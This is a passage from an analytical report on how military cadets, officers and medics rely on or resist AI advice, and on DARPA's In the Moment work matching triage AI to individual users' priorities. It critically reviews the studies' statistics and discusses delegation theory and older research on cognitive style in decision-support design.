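The first two rows give different rates because they have different denominators. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times in 516 rounds, or 3.9 per cent, but the AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rate. The adjusted figures also account for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the young adults.

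The "algorithm aversion" rates seem to show that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the analysis of the cadets probably included rounds in which the AI agreed with them, although Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which it contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets did 2,360 rounds, half of them easier ones, and the design gave them AI advice in four-ninths of the easier rounds. That makes about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

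If so, the AI gave correct advice in about 258 of the 516 rounds. Even if the cadets had guessed every first answer, they would have disagreed with the correct advice only about 129 times. Yet the researchers count 229 cases of aversion. In at least 100 of these, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and kept it. Keeping a right answer isn't aversion, so the similar rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are weak evidence of how willing either group was to accept a correction.

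This makes it harder to tell whether cadets were better judges of advice or just more stubborn. They changed 6.5 per cent of their answers overall, compared with 11.6 per cent for the young adults, and a group that changed its mind half as often would also follow wrong advice about half as often. (The researchers' summary tables give higher rates of switching, 14 and 23 per cent, without explaining the difference.)

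A rough calculation suggests that the cadets used advice better than the young adults. If exactly half the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a correct answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, so the advice helped them slightly. The young adults switched to a correct answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times, so the advice hurt them. But the AI could easily have been right in 20 more or fewer of the cadets' rounds by chance, which would be enough to reverse their gain.

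Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The young adults responded to neither description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it was sensible given what they had been told. But it couldn't have improved their accuracy, because the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other one. An army that teaches its officers to heed test results therefore has to make sure the results are accurate and apply to the conditions in which they will use the system.

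### Other explanations for the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. All cadets learn about working with AI, warfighting, and making decisions with serious consequences. They also knew more about AI than the young adults. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both factual questions about it correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the original survey.

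Being a cadet multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 0.39, even after the adjustments. If knowledge of AI were the reason, people with higher AI background scores should have followed wrong advice less often, but the score had no reliable effect in the researchers' statistical model. Something associated with West Point seems to matter that the score doesn't capture.

This test is limited because its model assumes that reliance rises or falls steadily with AI background. If reliance rises and then falls, as Horowitz and Kahn propose, the two trends could cancel out. But their curve doesn't clearly explain the cadets' results either. It peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41, which would make them among the people most likely to change their answers. The comparison is approximate because Kahn and colleagues calculated the score slightly differently, giving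 more weight to factual knowledge. In the raw averages, the peak comes at a lower score, and the cadets would be past it.

A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft, or tried harder. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the young adults got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. Someone who can see that an aircraft has the enemy's tail shape has less reason to accept a recommendation that it is friendly. The model adjusted for practice scores, which had no reliable effect, but five two-option questions are a crude test of skill, because a person who guesses will get at least four right about 19 per cent of the time.

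The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were American, while the young adults came from nine countries. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the young adults. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more able or disciplined before their training began.

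The young adults took part in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI chatbots familiar to the public, and the cadets took part in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter much, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. Their argument is convincing for the task itself but less so for how people respond to the advice. Over those three years, young civilians could have become more cautious too after seeing chatbots make confident mistakes, or less cautious after finding them useful. A new civilian sample would settle the question.

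Cadets' beliefs about AI may also have played a part. Overall trust in AI was almost the same in the two groups, but they disagreed about whether AI is generally more accurate than humans. Young adults who thought it was outnumbered those who didn't by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets the doubters outnumbered the believers by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more likely to find AI exciting and more likely to call it dangerous. Someone who likes AI but doubts that it is more accurate than people has little reason to give up her own answer for its advice, whatever her cognitive style.

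Nobody measured the cadets' cognitive style, so it remains a possible explanation for why they resisted wrong advice better. West Point may attract people who like to check things, or it may make cadets that way. Researchers could test cadets and students at a similarly selective civilian university when they arrive and again before they graduate. If the cadets already resisted wrong advice better on arrival, training could not be the whole reason. If the gap appeared only later, training would be a much better explanation, particularly if the cadets' cognitive-style scores had hardly changed.

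### Serving officers and soldiers

Cadets have not yet commanded anyone in a crisis. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are more senior than cadets and were mostly between 36 and 55. In October 2023 he gave them a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random. This lets the researcher estimate the effect of each feature separately.

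Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a powerful adversary. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, how much it contributed to the mission, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in it, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 when the AI had the highest precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest. Officers also trusted it more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, when humans kept some control over it, and when it was subject to international regulation.

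Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems, but the experiment measured trust, not reliance, since no officer received advice or had to act on it. The systems described also resembled weapons more than advisers. The descriptions specified whether the AI operated on the ground, in the air or in space, and gave the number of people who had died, which an official weighing advice in a crisis can't know in advance.

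Trust in AI differed only slightly between ranks, which Lushenko attributes to a strong professional culture among senior officers. That supports the idea that training makes officers more alike, but officers of the same rank can still have very different cognitive styles, which the average results could conceal.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli forces, used a realistic copy of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations.

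The Israeli personnel may have had good reasons for their caution, as may the American experts who were slower to use force when AI had analysed the intelligence. Someone who rejects a strike because it would kill many civilians may fully accept the system's identification of the target. According to the abstract, trust also varied with "individual predispositions", so people in the same armed forces did not all respond alike.

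These studies make it unlikely that military personnel simply obey AI. They don't show that military training produces calibrated reliance, because caution helps only when the advice is wrong. The professionals in Whyte's simulations, whose restraint depended partly on their training, could have hesitated over good advice as well as bad.

### Intuition and experience at work

Professional training may affect both how people decide and how they describe their decisions. In *Disinformation and Trust in digital environments*, Wylde, Petani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 specialists in cyber security, AI and information warfare about how far they relied on professional intuition when time was limited. Half of those in the military and defence said they relied on it very little or not at all, and a quarter said they relied on it heavily. In the private sector, 17 per cent said they relied on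 it little and 50 per cent heavily.

This could be a real difference in decision-making style. But Wylde and colleagues suggest that military personnel may see trusting intuition as cutting corners, or as making decisions they can't defend. An officer might therefore make a snap judgement, find reasons for it afterwards and sincerely describe himself as analytical. Officers who want to make a good impression tend to rate themselves as more rational on the style inventory. If the profession teaches people which answers are respectable, their scores will partly measure how well they have learned those answers.

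The survey is too small to establish the difference even in what people say. Wylde and colleagues don't give the number of military respondents, and percentages of 50, 25 and 25 could come from as few as four people. They ran no statistical tests. The results for experience are also uneven. Half of the respondents with less than a year in the job said they relied heavily on intuition, compared with 29 per cent of those with more than 15 years, but the first group was tiny.

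Respondents also had to imagine dreaming about a major power cut, then finding that data at work seemed to support the dream and that colleagues had dreamt something similar. Among people with 8 to 15 years of experience, 9 out of 19 chose to dismiss the coincidence as irrelevant. Among those with more than 15 years, 13 out of 27 chose to check the data again. Wylde and colleagues suggest that the mid-career group may be overconfident. Yet a dream is not evidence about a power grid, so dismissing it seems sensible as long as somebody still looks at the data. Researchers can't tell from this question whether the people who dismissed the coincidence would also have ignored the data.

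Experience should help most when similar cases recur. Wylde and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to argue that a surgeon's intuition is valuable for operations she performs regularly, but may make her overconfident when a problem is unusual. An officer who has spent years identifying ships on radar may be right to distrust an AI system that contradicts her. Even after twenty years of service, though, she has much less reason to trust her instincts about when a new AI system will fail, because she has seen few of its failures.

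Questionnaires and short experiments can't easily show how such officers come to use a system over months of work. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption* (2026) therefore examines AI adoption in defence by studying people in the workplaces where they use it. It questions whether the "rationalistic" approaches that defence organisations often take to adoption are appropriate. For example, planners might compare a system's error rate with an analyst's and expect officers to use whichever is more accurate. An experienced officer might ignore a more accurate system because it takes too long to load, or because her commander accepts only assessments signed by a named analyst. Observers in the room could notice both obstacles, while a survey might record her behaviour as distrust of AI or as an analytical style.

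## AI systems matched to the user's way of deciding

Armed forces can adapt an AI system to each officer instead of training officers to suit the system. DARPA is trying this in a programme called In the Moment. Its researchers build AI systems that decide as a particular person would, then test whether that person becomes more willing to let the system decide.

The DARPA programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. At its launch, DARPA (2022) contrasted it with the usual ways of developing AI, which need people to agree on the right outcome. If five surgeons would each treat a different patient first, a developer has no agreed answer for counting the system's errors, but can still check which surgeon's choices the system's resemble. The main test case is battlefield triage, in which a medic short of time and supplies decides whom to treat first.

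DARPA originally planned to copy respected experts. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, said in Stars and Stripes' *The military wants AI to replace human decision making in battle* (2022) that the algorithms would model "highly trusted humans". The main experiments have instead matched the system to the person judging it, and DARPA now describes the programme as a study of alignment with individuals. A novice may learn less from a system matched to her than from one that thinks like a veteran surgeon, because the matched system mostly repeats her own priorities.

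### From dilemmas to a profile

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers measure a person's key decision-maker attributes. The participant plays a combat medic and works through a series of dilemmas, each designed to reveal one attribute. One dilemma presents two casualties and five possible actions. Participants who favour the casualty more likely to survive score high on saving the most lives, while those who favour the more badly injured casualty score low. Other dilemmas measure how strongly the participant favours patients who are likely to recover a good quality of life.

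Averaging these scores would hide differences in how people decide. A medic who scored 0.5 on every dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have the same average as one who scored 1 on half the dilemmas and 0 on the rest. The researchers therefore turn each person's answers into a probability distribution, which shows how often he or she gives each kind of answer. They use kernel density estimation, which replaces each answer with a small hump on the scale and adds the humps into a smooth curve.

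A small internal test supported using distributions rather than a single number as the target. With a single number, even AI decisions that the researchers had written to match the target scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. Distributions spread the scores out, which made good matches easier to tell from bad ones.

A smooth curve can suggest more certainty than the data support. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 dilemmas per person for each scenario, but they used far fewer.

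### Tuning a system and scoring the match

The programme's developers have tuned AI systems in several ways. One system searches a library of past triage decisions for similar cases and favours those that fit the desired profile. Others use a large language model, and the simplest method is to describe the desired attribute in the model's instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief is more seriously injured. The model chooses to treat the thief first by default, but when told to give weight to moral desert, it chooses the other person, citing their greater "moral merit".

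*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, a software company working on the programme, describes another method. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the system then calculates which rating is closest to the user's target and picks that option. If treating the thief rates 0.1 for moral desert and treating the other person rates 0.8, the system would choose the other person for a user with a target of 0.9 and the thief for a user with a target of 0.2.

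Even a system tuned to match the user may depart from its target in one case out of four. Ravichandran and colleagues tested this kind of tuning on dilemmas from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which drew its attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. An untuned model tends to give the same answer whether the target level of an attribute is high or low, so it matches about half the time. With instructions, four language models matched the target in 66 to 75 per cent of cases on average, and a model built to represent human values reached 83 per cent.

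To score the match between a person and a system, the researchers use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* ÷ *mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ* ÷ *mᵢ*), where *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*) ÷ 2

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the person's answers in category *i*, *qᵢ* is the system's share, and Σ sums over all categories. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

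Suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80 per cent of dilemmas and to treat the worst injured in the other 20 per cent. System A splits 60 to 40, so the averages are 70 and 30 per cent. The medic's sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.037. The system's is 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.033. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.035. System B reverses the medic's priorities, splitting 20 to 80, and its divergence from her is 0.278.

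Subtracting the divergence from 1 gives a score where higher means a closer match. System B reverses the medic's priorities but would still score 0.72, which sounds like a good match. These scores are useful for comparing systems, but they aren't percentages of agreement.

The formula also doesn't account for which cases the answers came from. If a medic chooses to save the most lives in 50 of 100 dilemmas and a system does so in the other 50, their divergence is 0, even though they disagree on all 100.

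### From a null result to a preference

In experiments by Cohn and colleagues, participants read the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, then rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they were to let it make similar decisions. Nobody told them whether a decision-maker was a person or an AI system.

The first proper trial, with 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, found no significant link between alignment and trust, either for saving the most lives or for quality of life. Cohn and colleagues blame the small number of dilemmas, about 12 for each attribute, and scenarios that left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities. The trial also had few participants. If each had given only one rating, the trial would have had less than a one in four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, the size that a later study found. Each gave several,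 which improved that chance, but the result doesn't show that matching has no effect.

For the next study, the researchers added a standard estimate of injury severity to each casualty and cut the scenarios to six dilemmas each. They also showed participants the options that the decision-maker had turned down, and tried a new way of building distributions from few answers. This time alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but only for saving the most lives. The researchers made all these changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which one made the difference.

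Cohn and colleagues then rescored the same data. Experts had originally given each answer a fixed score. The researchers now inferred each person's profile by comparing their answers with those of a larger group who faced the same dilemmas. With this method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method is arguably better because it takes account of how people answer each dilemma, but the researchers developed it after the old one gave a disappointing result. Trying two methods on an attribute with no real effect raises the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to as much as 10. The rescored result would be more convincing if the same method had worked on new participants.

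McVay, de Visser and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed up to 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions from a closely matched system, a badly matched one and an untuned baseline. Closer alignment correlated with higher trust, at 0.22 for systems tuned to a single attribute and 0.23 for those tuned to several. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

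A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust, which is compatible with people choosing the matched system 85 per cent of the time. Suppose every medic rates the matched system a tenth of a point above the baseline, but generous medics give both about 4 out of 5 and strict ones give both about 2. Alignment would then explain almost none of the variation in ratings, yet everyone would choose the matched system. The 85 per cent shows that people can tell the systems apart and fairly consistently prefer one, but it is weak evidence of how much they trust either.

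It also does not show that medics would delegate 85 per cent of their decisions, because keeping the decision was not one of the options. Descriptions of the programme sometimes confuse preference with delegation. Kitware's account of the first phase gives the goal of the second as raising the preference for matched systems over baselines from 60 to 85 per cent, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. People choosing at random between two systems would pick the matched one half the time, so 60 per cent was only 10 percentage points above chance.

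McVay and colleagues also found that people's answers to the dilemmas predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This makes it less likely that the profiles only reflect how people answer multiple-choice questions, though the researchers' slides don't give the size of these effects.

The preference may have another explanation. If nearly all medics have similar priorities, a system matched to one will suit the others too, and they may prefer it because they all consider its decisions better. Researchers could check this by having each medic choose between a system matched to her and one matched to a colleague with different priorities.

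### Explanations, and a British trial

Explanations could also increase users' trust in a system. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* with 263 civilians without medical training, recruited mostly through Reddit. Participants made four triage decisions. After each one, they saw a synthetic decision-maker make either the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Some saw an explanation automatically, some had to press a button for it, and some got none.

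Among people who could press the button, agreeing with the decision-maker multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Having no explanation multiplied the odds by 0.64 among people who disagreed, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). These figures don't support Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. Among people who agreed, having no explanation multiplied the odds by about 0.90, so if anything explanations mattered less to them. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

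This experiment measured alignment more crudely than the others. It counted participants as aligned if they saw the decision-maker make the same choice they did, whatever their reasons. The result resembles the finding that people trust advisers who agree with them, and it can be explained without a theory of attributes.

Two publications in 2025 report related work. In May, Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented a four-page conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (2025). *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October, also concerns triage decisions with no single right answer. It reports that this alignment predicts whether people trust AI systems and delegate to them.

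Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a trial with DARPA's tools in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants at Merville Barracks and Brize Norton first revealed their priorities in desktop and virtual-reality exercises. They then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" who either shared those priorities or didn't, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still under way. The results will be useful because a trial with another country's medics is a fairer test than another analysis of the same data.

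Hiding the AI stops people's opinions of AI from affecting their ratings. But medics in the field will know that they are handing a patient to a machine, and the experiments that hid the AI can't show whether a good match would overcome any dislike of algorithms or wish to stay in control.

### Values more than cognitive styles

Cohn and colleagues describe key decision-maker attributes as differences in decision-making style. Most of the attributes used in the experiments on medical and military staff concern what people value, as the table shows.

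| Attribute | What a high scorer does | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| **Saving the most lives** | Favours the treatment plan with the most survivors | Values |
| **Quality of life** | Favours patients likely to recover good functioning | Values |
| **Merit focus** | Gives weight to who was to blame for the incident | Values |
| **Affiliation focus** | Favours casualties close to his or her own unit | Values and loyalty |
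| **Personal safety** | Protects himself or herself when the scene is dangerous | Values and attitude to risk |
| **Search or stay** | Looks for more casualties instead of staying with the current one | Priorities, perhaps also style |

Two medics with the same merit focus may have very different cognitive styles. One may decide in five seconds, while the other reads every vital sign twice. In these experiments, they could still have identical profiles and get the same AI system.

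The programme's early plans covered more of what this report calls cognitive style. DARPA (2023) listed how an algorithm assesses a situation, uses its knowledge of the subject and responds to time pressure, as well as the values it applies. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) also mentioned risk tolerance, rule following, personality and expertise. But the trust results come mainly from the attributes in the table, and they don't show whether an official with a high need for closure would prefer a system that commits to an answer early, or someone who enjoys effortful thinking would prefer one that keeps listing alternatives.

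### Whether the added trust is deserved

Shared values are a sensible reason to trust a system that will decide in one's place. A patient choosing a relative to make medical decisions for her would reasonably pick someone who shares her wishes. A medic has a similar reason to prefer a delegate with her priorities when there is no right answer about whom to treat first. Selective adherence is different because it concerns advice about facts.

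But triage also depends on facts. Two medics who both want to save the most lives may disagree about whether a casualty will survive another hour, and a system that matches a medic's priorities can still misjudge who is bleeding internally. None of the experiments described here varied how well the system judged the facts, so they can't show whether people trusted the matched system more than its competence warranted.

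A better experiment would offer medics two systems, one that shares their priorities but often misjudges injuries and one that has somewhat different priorities but judges injuries well. Researchers could then see whether medics notice the errors. If medics kept choosing the matched system even when its mistakes led to more deaths than the other system's, matching would have made their reliance less well calibrated to the systems' accuracy.

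The programme treats trust itself as the aim, which makes this problem easy to overlook. Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. By that definition, a system that persuaded medics to delegate too much would count as a success. Cohn and colleagues go further and present the alignment score as a measure of *trustworthiness*. A close match may be one reason to trust a system, but the score doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the system is trustworthy.

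### Shared blind spots

Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that matching could amplify individual biases. They give the example of a medic who cares strongly about quality of life, whose system might give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. A colleague might object to such a decision, but the matched system would support it while appearing to be an independent second opinion.

The researchers reply that personalised systems must complement official medical rules and never override them. This would work where the rules are clear. The First Geneva Convention, for example, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A system that followed this rule would have to ignore a medic's preference for treating her own unit first, or the victim before the attacker, however accurately the researchers had measured that preference. But the reply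 doesn't help where the rules give no guidance, which is where matching the system to the user has the most influence.

Shared habits of perception would be even more dangerous. Suppose a medic overlooks internal bleeding in 20 of every 100 casualties who have it. A system that misses just as many overall, but independently of her, would miss only about 4 of those 20 and catch the other 16. A system with the same overall accuracy but habits like hers might miss 15 of the 20 and catch only 5, which would make it much less useful as a check.

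The existing systems match priorities, so they may not share this kind of error with their users. But the programme's model of decision-making also includes attributes that affect how people read a situation, such as what they notice and how they perceive risk. Matching those would come closer to matching cognitive style, but would also make shared mistakes more likely. In the invented border crisis, a system matched to the official who has long expected an attack might learn to give fuel trucks as much weight as he does.

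A system matched to a medic's priorities could still give her information she lacks. In the Stars and Stripes interview, Turek said that AI could keep track of a nearby hospital's drugs, blood supply and staff, which no single person could hold in mind. To keep this benefit, designers would have to match the system's priorities to the user's without changing its estimates of the facts.

Even then, matching could confuse a group. The defence adviser and the diplomat described earlier agreed on the chance of an attack but feared different mistakes. If each had a matched system, one system would recommend mobilising and the other waiting. The minister might conclude that the systems had assessed the neighbour's intentions differently, when their assessments were the same. An unmatched system that gave both officials the same probability would make it clearer that they disagreed about values.

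Matching an AI system to the user's way of deciding is easier to defend when the system acts in the user's place than when it advises them. A medic busy with one casualty may want a system to treat the next as she would. If she is making the decision herself, she already knows her own priorities and may benefit more from hearing an objection.

### When a less aligned system is the better delegate

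A delegate can also be worth using even if its values differ from the user's. People pay financial advisers fees they would rather avoid because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) formalizes this with three factors. *Accuracy* is how good the delegate's beliefs are, *alignment* is how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and *reach* is what it can do that the person can't.

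The theory distinguishes between letting a delegate make any decision and letting it make only decisions of a certain kind. Letting it make any decision requires near-perfect alignment, which means that a person who knew what the delegate believed and wanted would have to share its preference between any two options. Few people would agree that closely with a colleague, let alone an AI system. Letting it make only certain kinds of decisions requires just that it do better on average in the decisions it is likely to face.

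Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points. Alice can open it or leave it shut for 0. Opening it gains her 2 points on average. She can also delegate the decision to Bob, who first learns one of the three scores that the box doesn't contain. But Bob's preferences differ from hers. Half the time opening the box is worth 4 points more to him than to Alice, and half the time 3 points less, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it opened. If Alice delegates to him, she gains about 1.92 points on average, slightly less than by deciding for herself.

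A small change to the example reverses the answer. If opening the box were always worth 1 point less to Bob than to Alice, his values would still differ from hers, but he would make the same decisions as someone who shared them. Alice would then gain an average of 2.33 points by choosing Bob, compared with 2 from a delegate who agreed with her perfectly but knew no more than she did. She should choose Bob, because his disagreement is too small to outweigh the benefit of his knowledge.

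In another of their examples, a cautious expert is worth hiring even though he charges Alice $50. This example is less convincing because it depends on a scoring rule that penalises missed gains as well as losses. Counting only money, Alice would lose about $27 on average by hiring him and nothing by leaving the box shut.

A delegate that can take actions the person can't may be valuable even if it is no wiser. In a third example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open two good boxes that she can't. He gains 1.9 points on average, while she gains about 0.7. A triage system that could find free beds at a distant hospital would have this kind of advantage. The ability to take more actions can also do harm, for example if a system that can order evacuations orders the wrong ones.

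The theory assumes that both sides have consistent preferences and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks. They suggest that people could learn by trial and error whom to delegate to, but note that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise. For example, a medic can't find out how good a system is by letting it make bad choices for fifty casualties.

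*Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which draws on economic theories of delegation, argues that a delegate needs enough discretion as well as enough alignment. An AI system tuned to reproduce its user's choices exactly would have little room to use its better information.

Matching a system to its user helps more when more decisions depend on the user's priorities. Suppose a matched system judges the facts correctly in 80 per cent of the decisions that depend on facts, and chooses as the medic would in 90 per cent of those that depend on priorities. For an unmatched system, the figures are 90 and 60 per cent. If 20 of every 100 decisions depend on priorities, a medic who knew all the facts would endorse 82 of the matched system's decisions and 84 of the unmatched system's. If 50 depend on priorities, she would endorse 85 and 75. The two systems perform equally when a quarter of the decisions depend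 on priorities.

A medic choosing between these systems would have trouble knowing which situation she was in. She can tell from a few decisions whether a system shares her priorities, but she may learn about its errors on internal bleeding only hours later from the hospital, if at all. She might therefore choose the matched system in both situations.

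## Designing decision support for people who think differently

Designers can also adapt a system that only gives advice. Some AI systems change the recommendation itself to match how the user makes decisions, but an adaptive interface changes only how and when the user sees it. One official might get a detailed table and her colleague a one-line summary of the same assessment. Designers could instead build a single interface that works well enough for everyone. Researchers first argued about this choice in the 1970s, when companies were starting to give managers computer-generated reports.

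### Fitting reports to managers

In 1977, when designers learned about users mainly by watching and interviewing them, *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems* proposed that they also measure users' cognitive styles and traits such as resistance to change. An earlier experiment, reported in *Cognitive Style and the Acceptance of Management Science Recommendations* (1973), gave the idea some support. Whether people accepted written recommendations depended partly on their cognitive style, and also on whether they were graduate students or practising managers, so designers couldn't safely use results from students to build systems for managers. By 1979, according to the review *Individual Differences and MIS Success*, researchers had studied differences between users far more than any other influence on whether information systems succeeded.

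Designing different interfaces for different cognitive styles is justified only if different formats work best for different groups. *The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance* (1979) describes a test of this with 403 people. The researchers classed them as more or less analytic using the Embedded Figures Test, in which people look for a simple shape hidden in a complex one. Each person then answered 20 questions using one of five reports, which presented the same data as raw numbers, as percentages or as one of three kinds of graph. The analytic group did better with every report, and both groups did worse with the reports that people considered more complex. A company could therefore have given everyone the simplest report. Because the Embedded Figures Test has right answers, the analytic group's lead may have come partly from ability rather than style.

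Even when the best format differs between people, designers need an accurate way to sort them. Suppose half of a ministry's officials are analytic and correctly interpret 80 per cent of assessments shown in a table and 70 per cent of those shown in a graph. The other half are intuitive and correctly interpret 55 per cent from a table and 65 per cent from a graph. If everyone gets the same format, the average is 67.5 per cent with either one. If everyone gets the format that suits them, the average rises to 72.5 per cent. If the ministry sorts officials with a questionnaire that classifies only 70 per cent of each group correctly, the average is 69.5 per cent, so more than half of the benefit is lost.

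### Huber's objection and Robey's reply

The management scholar George Huber argued in *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs* (1983) that designers should stop trying to fit systems to users' cognitive styles. He concluded from the literature that research on cognitive style was an unsatisfactory basis for design rules and that further research was unlikely to provide a better one. He advised managers to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to design a system around pencil-and-paper tests of its users' styles. Huber recalled in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* (2007) that he wrote the article after a year of recruiting at the University of Wisconsin, when more than half of the applicants for information systems posts listed cognitive style as a main interest.

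*A Critique of Cognitive Styles Theory and Research* had already criticized the research for inadequate theory, many poorly validated tests, and faulty designs. Researchers disputed even the test used in a prominent series of experiments. *On the Validity of the Analytic-Heuristic Instrument Utilized in "The Minnesota Experiments"* presents one side of the argument over whether the test captured the full difference between analytic and intuitive people.

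These weaknesses support Huber's first conclusion better than his second, because better theories and tests could in principle remove them. His pessimism about future research is also hard to check because, by his own account, hardly anyone worked on the subject after his article, though he allowed that there might have been other reasons for this. *Research issues of internet-integrated cognitive style* (2012) attributes the decline to a lack of usable results, but a field that few people study will produce few results even if the idea is sound.

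Daniel Robey's reply, *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*, accepted that research on cognitive style had not produced usable design rules and would not. He still thought awareness of style could be valuable during a system's development. For example, a developer who enjoys detail might learn early that the officials who will use her system don't, and test a shorter display with them, without having to sort them into types.

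Robey and Taggart (1982) had also suggested a different basis for design in *Human Information Processing in Information and Decision Support Systems*, arguing that a system should support the kind of thinking a task requires, including intuition. In the border crisis, officials could count brigades from a table, but they might judge the neighbour's intentions better from a map showing how the units moved. The same official needs both displays, whatever her cognitive style. Robey and Taggart based their argument partly on an outdated contrast between a logical left and an intuitive right half of the brain, but matching displays to tasks makes sense without it.

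Some later studies suggest that cognitive style still deserves attention. Green and Hughes (1986), in *Effects of Decision Support Systems Training and Cognitive Style*, studied 63 managers and found that training affected their first use of a decision-support system differently depending on their cognitive style. A ministry might therefore do better to vary the training than the software. *The effects of cognitive style and model type* (2001) warns that intuitive people may reject a complicated model however precise it is. If so, a more sophisticated AI system could lead the officials who most need its help to wrongly reject its advice more often.

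### Making everyone think before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes every user think before accepting advice, so it works without knowing anyone's cognitive style. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 American online workers and a simulated AI system. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The AI system was right for 75 per cent of the meals. For the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

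Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows the results for meals where the AI system was wrong, with participants divided at the middle score for need for cognition.

| | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone: chose the right ingredient** | 8% | 27% |
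| **Everyone: followed the wrong suggestion** | 64% | 48% |
| **High need for cognition: chose the right ingredient** | 8% | 29% |
| **High need for cognition: followed the wrong suggestion** | 77% | 57% |
| **Low need for cognition: chose the right ingredient** | 9% | 26% |
| **Low need for cognition: followed the wrong suggestion** | 50% | 37% |

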